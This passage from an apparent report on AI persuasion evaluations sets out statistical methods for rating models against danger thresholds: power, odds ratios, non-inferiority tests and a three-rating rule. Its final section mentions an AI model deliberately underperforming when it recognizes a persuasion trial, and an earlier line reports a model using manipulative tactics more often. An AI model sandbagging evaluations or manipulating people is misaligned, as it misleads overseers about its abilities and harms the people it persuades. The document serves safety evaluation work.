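The report doesn't show how the 421 people were divided between the two models. Assume an even split, with about 210 people each, and suppose that 40% of those who talked to the older model changed their view. The smallest difference that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time is then

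(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6/210) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

If the newer model had changed the minds of 50% of people instead of 40%, the test would have missed the difference nearly half the time. It would have detected a rise of 5 percentage points only about 18% of the time. (If 421 people talked to each model, the detectable difference falls to about 9 points.)

Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss a gradual increase in persuasiveness. If four releases in a row each add 5 percentage points, there is a 45% chance that none of the four comparisons is significant, even though the total increase is 20 points. Google avoids this problem by defining its critical level by harm relative to a world without generative AI. The comparison with the cards, which Gemini 3 Pro beat on most measures, therefore matters more for the rating than the comparison with the previous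 model.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it more effective at changing minds, but that is only mildly reassuring because the test was so insensitive.

The company also checked the results against its alert thresholds, but outsiders can't repeat that check because the thresholds are unpublished.

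### An odds ratio of 3.6

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change relative to a non-AI baseline. The company said that this was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and that Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't reached the alert threshold. If the threshold is on the same scale, it must be above 3.6.

An odds ratio of 3.6 can describe very different effects. If 5% of people change their minds after reading the cards, it means about 16% do after talking to the AI. If 40% do after reading the cards, it means 71% do after talking to the AI. Readers also need the percentages to judge the harm.

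The odds ratio also needs a confidence interval. With 210 people talking to the AI, 189 reading cards and 40% of the card readers changing their minds, the 95% interval for 3.6 would run from about 2.4 to 5.5, which includes an alert threshold of 5. But 3.6 is the highest of several results, so luck has probably inflated it.

Google's later report on Gemini 4 Argon has about 15 pages on manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It has separate parts on threat models, outside testing and how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability.

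### Testing for an upper limit

Medical researchers use a standard method, the non-inferiority test, to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by less than a margin they chose in advance. Applied to persuasion, the test starts by assuming that the AI's advantage is at or above the threshold, and the developer must produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual test starts instead by assuming no advantage.

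In practice, the developer calculates the 95% upper limit and checks whether it is below the threshold. For the average of the twelve invented topics, the random-effects model gives

1.0 + 1.80 × 0.86 = 2.5 points,

where 1.80 is the one-sided multiplier for twelve topics. The average advantage is therefore below 5 points, and would be below a threshold of 3 as well. If the true average were exactly 3, an estimate of 1.0 or lower would occur only about 2% of the time.

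A developer that wants a reassuring result benefits from a small, noisy trial under the usual test, but from a large, careful one under a non-inferiority test, because a noisy estimate has a high upper confidence limit. This incentive to run better trials is the best argument for making developers prove safety rather than critics prove danger.

With the reversal, a harmless model can fail because the developer couldn't afford enough participants, and a model just below the threshold will fail in almost any trial of realistic size.

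### Clearing every topic

Some rules require the model to be below the threshold on every topic. The appropriate method for these rules is an intersection-union test, in which the developer runs a separate non-inferiority test on each topic and clears the model only if it passes all of them.

A rule that clears the model only if every topic passes needs no correction for multiple testing. If the model is dangerous on at least one topic, the developer can clear it by mistake only by clearing that topic by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other topics also have to pass, which can only lower the chance of a mistake. This holds however the results depend on each other, even if all the topics share participants or a human comparator.

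The developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons when it acts on topics separately, for example by lifting restrictions on each topic that passes. With a 3-point threshold, the invented topics with estimates of −1, −2, −3 and −3 pass. After Holm's correction, only the two at −3 pass.

### The invented results under each rule

The table applies 3-point and 5-point thresholds to the invented set. The pooled figures come from the random-effects model, and the limits are one-sided 95% limits, except where the table gives a range for τ. The weighted mean gives the two highest-scoring topics four times the weight of the others, on the assumption that the developer chose those weights before the trial.

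| Measure | Estimate | Evidence | Rating at 3 points | Rating at 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean across all such topics | 1.0 | Upper limit 2.5 | Below | Below |
| Weighted mean of the tested topics | 2.5 | Limits 1.3 and 3.7 | Not settled | Below |
| 90th percentile | 3.8 | 1.9 to 7.0 for plausible values of τ | Not settled | Not settled |
| Share of topics above the threshold, with 10% allowed | 18% above 3 points, 4% above 5 | 0.2% to 34%, and 0% to 20%, for plausible values of τ | Not settled | Not settled |
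| Referendum, if named in advance | 6.0 | Limits 2.7 and 9.3 | Not settled | Not settled |
| Top topic, if picked afterwards | 6.0 | Simultaneous lower limit 0.7 | Not settled | Not settled |
| Every tested topic | – | Four of twelve pass at 3 points, seven at 5 | Not settled | Not settled |

None of the measures shows that the model is above either threshold, and only the mean shows that it is below both. If the developer ignored the uncertainty in the estimates, it would rate the 90th percentile above 3 points and the referendum above both thresholds.

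Limiting the 90th percentile is equivalent to limiting the share of topics above a threshold. If no more than 10% of topics are above 5 points, the 90th percentile can't be above 5 points.

The result for the mean at 3 points involved some luck. If the true average is 1 point and τ is 2.2, the upper limit would fall below 3 in only about 70% of trials of this size, and below 5 in more than 99%.

### How many people it takes to clear a topic

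To have a 90% chance of clearing one topic at a 3-point threshold when the true advantage is 1 point, a developer needs

2 × 20² × (1.645 + 1.28)²/(3 − 1)² = about 1,710 people per group,

compared with 200 in the invented trial. The 20 is the standard deviation of people's shifts. If it were 25, the number would be about 2,680.

The required sample size depends most on the distance between the true advantage and the threshold. If the true advantage is 2 points instead of 1, the trial needs four times as many people, about 6,850 per group. If it is 3 points or more, the topic should not be cleared, and no trial can be expected to clear it.

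Requiring every topic to pass takes more participants per topic. If each of twelve tests has a 90% chance of passing, all twelve pass only 28% of the time. The table gives the total number of participants needed for a 90% chance that every topic passes, assuming a true advantage of 1 point on each.

| Topics to clear | 3-point threshold | 5-point threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,400 | 860 |
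| 3 | 14,400 | 3,600 |
| 12 | 77,600 | 19,400 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited over 80,000 participants for dozens of studies in two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Clearing twelve topics at 3 points would take almost as many people to rate one model once. Clearing three topics at 5 points is much more practical, since it would take about half the 6,923 people recruited for four preregistered experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

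Reusing participants further reduces the number of people needed. Those 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations, or about 2.7 each. At that rate, the developer could run the 77,600 conversations with about 28,000 people. As long as each person discusses each topic at most once, the standard error for each topic doesn't change. The developer should randomize the order of topics in case one conversation affects the next.

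A developer with a limited budget should therefore require only a few topics to clear individually, chosen for their potential harm, and use the mean for the rest. Testing all twelve at the invented trial's size would be almost pointless, because even if the true advantage were 1 point on every topic, all twelve would pass at 3 points only about once in ten million trials.

### A rule with three ratings

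A yes-or-no rule has to treat an inconclusive trial as either safe or dangerous. A better rule also allows "not settled", but attaches a consequence to it so that the developer can't leave the matter there. With a danger threshold of 5 points and an alert threshold of 3, it could read:

1. **Above:** The lower limit is above 5 points. The developer applies the safeguards its framework requires.
2. **Below:** The upper limit is below 5 points. If it is also below 3, the developer waits for the next scheduled test. If not, the model has reached the alert threshold, and the developer studies it more closely and tests again sooner.
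3. **Not settled:** The limits lie on either side of 5 points. The developer applies the same safeguards as for "above" and retests on new participants.

Google DeepMind has a category similar to "not settled". It used this category for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think when it couldn't at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis later put the model below that level. The company also adds a safety margin because its tests and its understanding of the threats have limits that a statistical interval doesn't cover.

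The gap between the two thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls a "safety buffer", has to be larger than the progress models make between tests. In the invented rule, the buffer is large enough if the AI's advantage grows by less than 2 points between tests. That may be optimistic, because in the 707-issue study the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.2 points further than the version from seven months earlier.

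Retesting needs a limit too. If each trial has a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true effect is exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one of two trials clears it is nearly 10%. To correct for this, the developer can allow only one retest and use ordinary 95% intervals in both trials, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Using these intervals wouldn't change any rating in the table of invented results.

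Suppose the developer retests the referendum with 3,400 people per group, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. These are four possible outcomes:

| New estimate | 95% interval | Rating | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Below | Waits for the next scheduled test |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | Below, alert threshold reached | Studies the model and tests again sooner |
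| 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 | Not settled | Keeps the safeguards |
| 6.5 | 5.5 to 7.5 | Above | Keeps the safeguards |

After the final retest, "not settled" has the same practical effect as "above". The developer of a model at 4.5 points could fairly object to being penalized because the model is hard to measure, since even 6,800 people couldn't settle its rating. But wrongly clearing the model might harm everyone else more than the safeguards burden the developer. The developer can also drop the safeguards if a later trial, planned in the same way, clears the model.

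### What to register and publish

Earlier sections described how to register a primary test. A rating needs a registered decision rule as well, so before the trial the developer should write down:

- the measure that decides the rating, the topics it covers and any harm weights
- the danger and alert thresholds, in the same units as the trial, and the reasoning that connects them to harm
- the chance it accepts of clearing a dangerous model and of failing to clear a harmless one, with the number of participants this requires
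- the final model version, the prompt, the comparator and the treatment of refusals
- the number of retests and the rule for choosing their topics
- the action it will take for each of the three ratings.

The choice of units can change the rating. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues described AI as nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, and in another version as more than three times as effective. If a developer had set its threshold at a ratio of three, those two descriptions would produce opposite ratings.

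A retest or a selection stage can have its own registration. The same researchers selected strong human persuaders in a four-round tournament, which they preregistered separately from the experiments that followed.

Afterwards, the developer should publish the thresholds, any departures from the plan, and a table with the number of participants, the estimate and the standard error for every topic. The table should give the effects of the AI and the comparator separately, so readers can see whether a small difference came from a weak AI or a strong comparator. If naming the most persuasive topics might help propagandists, the developer can replace the names with codes and give the key to an auditor.

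King announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run human studies with the method from its nine manipulation experiments. Outside researchers can use them to test a released model, but they would also need the company's thresholds to check the model's rating.

Suppose the invented developer registered two measures, the mean and the referendum, and decided that both must be below 5 points for a rating of "below". Its published summary could be short:

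> The persuasion rating is not settled. Across the population of topics we registered, the model's average advantage over a human writer is below our danger threshold of 5 points (estimate 1.0, 95% interval −0.9 to 2.9). On the referendum, which we named in advance as high-risk, we can't rule out an advantage above the threshold (estimate 6.0, interval 2.1 to 9.9). We are applying the safeguards for a model above the threshold and will retest the referendum once, with 3,400 new people per group.

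This is a single rating, but a reader can see which result prevented a better one.

### How developers could game the rule

Even with a detailed rule, a developer may still be able to get the rating it wants. The simplest way is to repeat the trial until the model passes. A model whose true effect is exactly at the threshold has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent trials at the 5% level. A register of trials reveals this only if it includes trials of near-identical versions of the model. Otherwise, the developer can make a trivial change to the model and call the next trial a first test.

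A developer could also move the threshold, as Google allows itself to do with alert thresholds. This can be sensible, because the first threshold may have been a poor guess, but it makes ratings hard to compare over time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind then changed its framework, and the later Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold under the new version. The company said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but readers can't tell how much of the change in status came from the models rather than the threshold. Rating the previous model under both the old and new rules would let readers separate the two effects.

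Thresholds based partly on judgement are even harder to check. Google says its alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. A developer that uses expert judgement could record what each expert concluded before seeing the persuasion results, and why.

A developer could also weaken the AI's side of the trial with a mediocre prompt, a short time limit or an early version of the model. The best protection is to let an outside team try to make the model more persuasive before the trial begins, and then test the strongest setup it finds. The team needs the final version of the model, but for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave outside testers a similar earlier version and relied on its own checks to conclude that the final one wasn't materially more capable.

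A developer could also get around the rule by pointing to other companies' models. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but if every developer used it, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. A developer should therefore keep this argument out of the persuasion rating and state it separately in the release decision.

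Finally, a model might hold back during a trial if it recognizes it is being tested. The Google report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Persuasion trials are easy to recognize when every conversation starts with the same instruction to change someone's mind about a policy. Developers can vary the instructions and check a sample of conversations for half-hearted arguments, but if a model reduced its effort only slightly, the result would look the same as a lack of ability.
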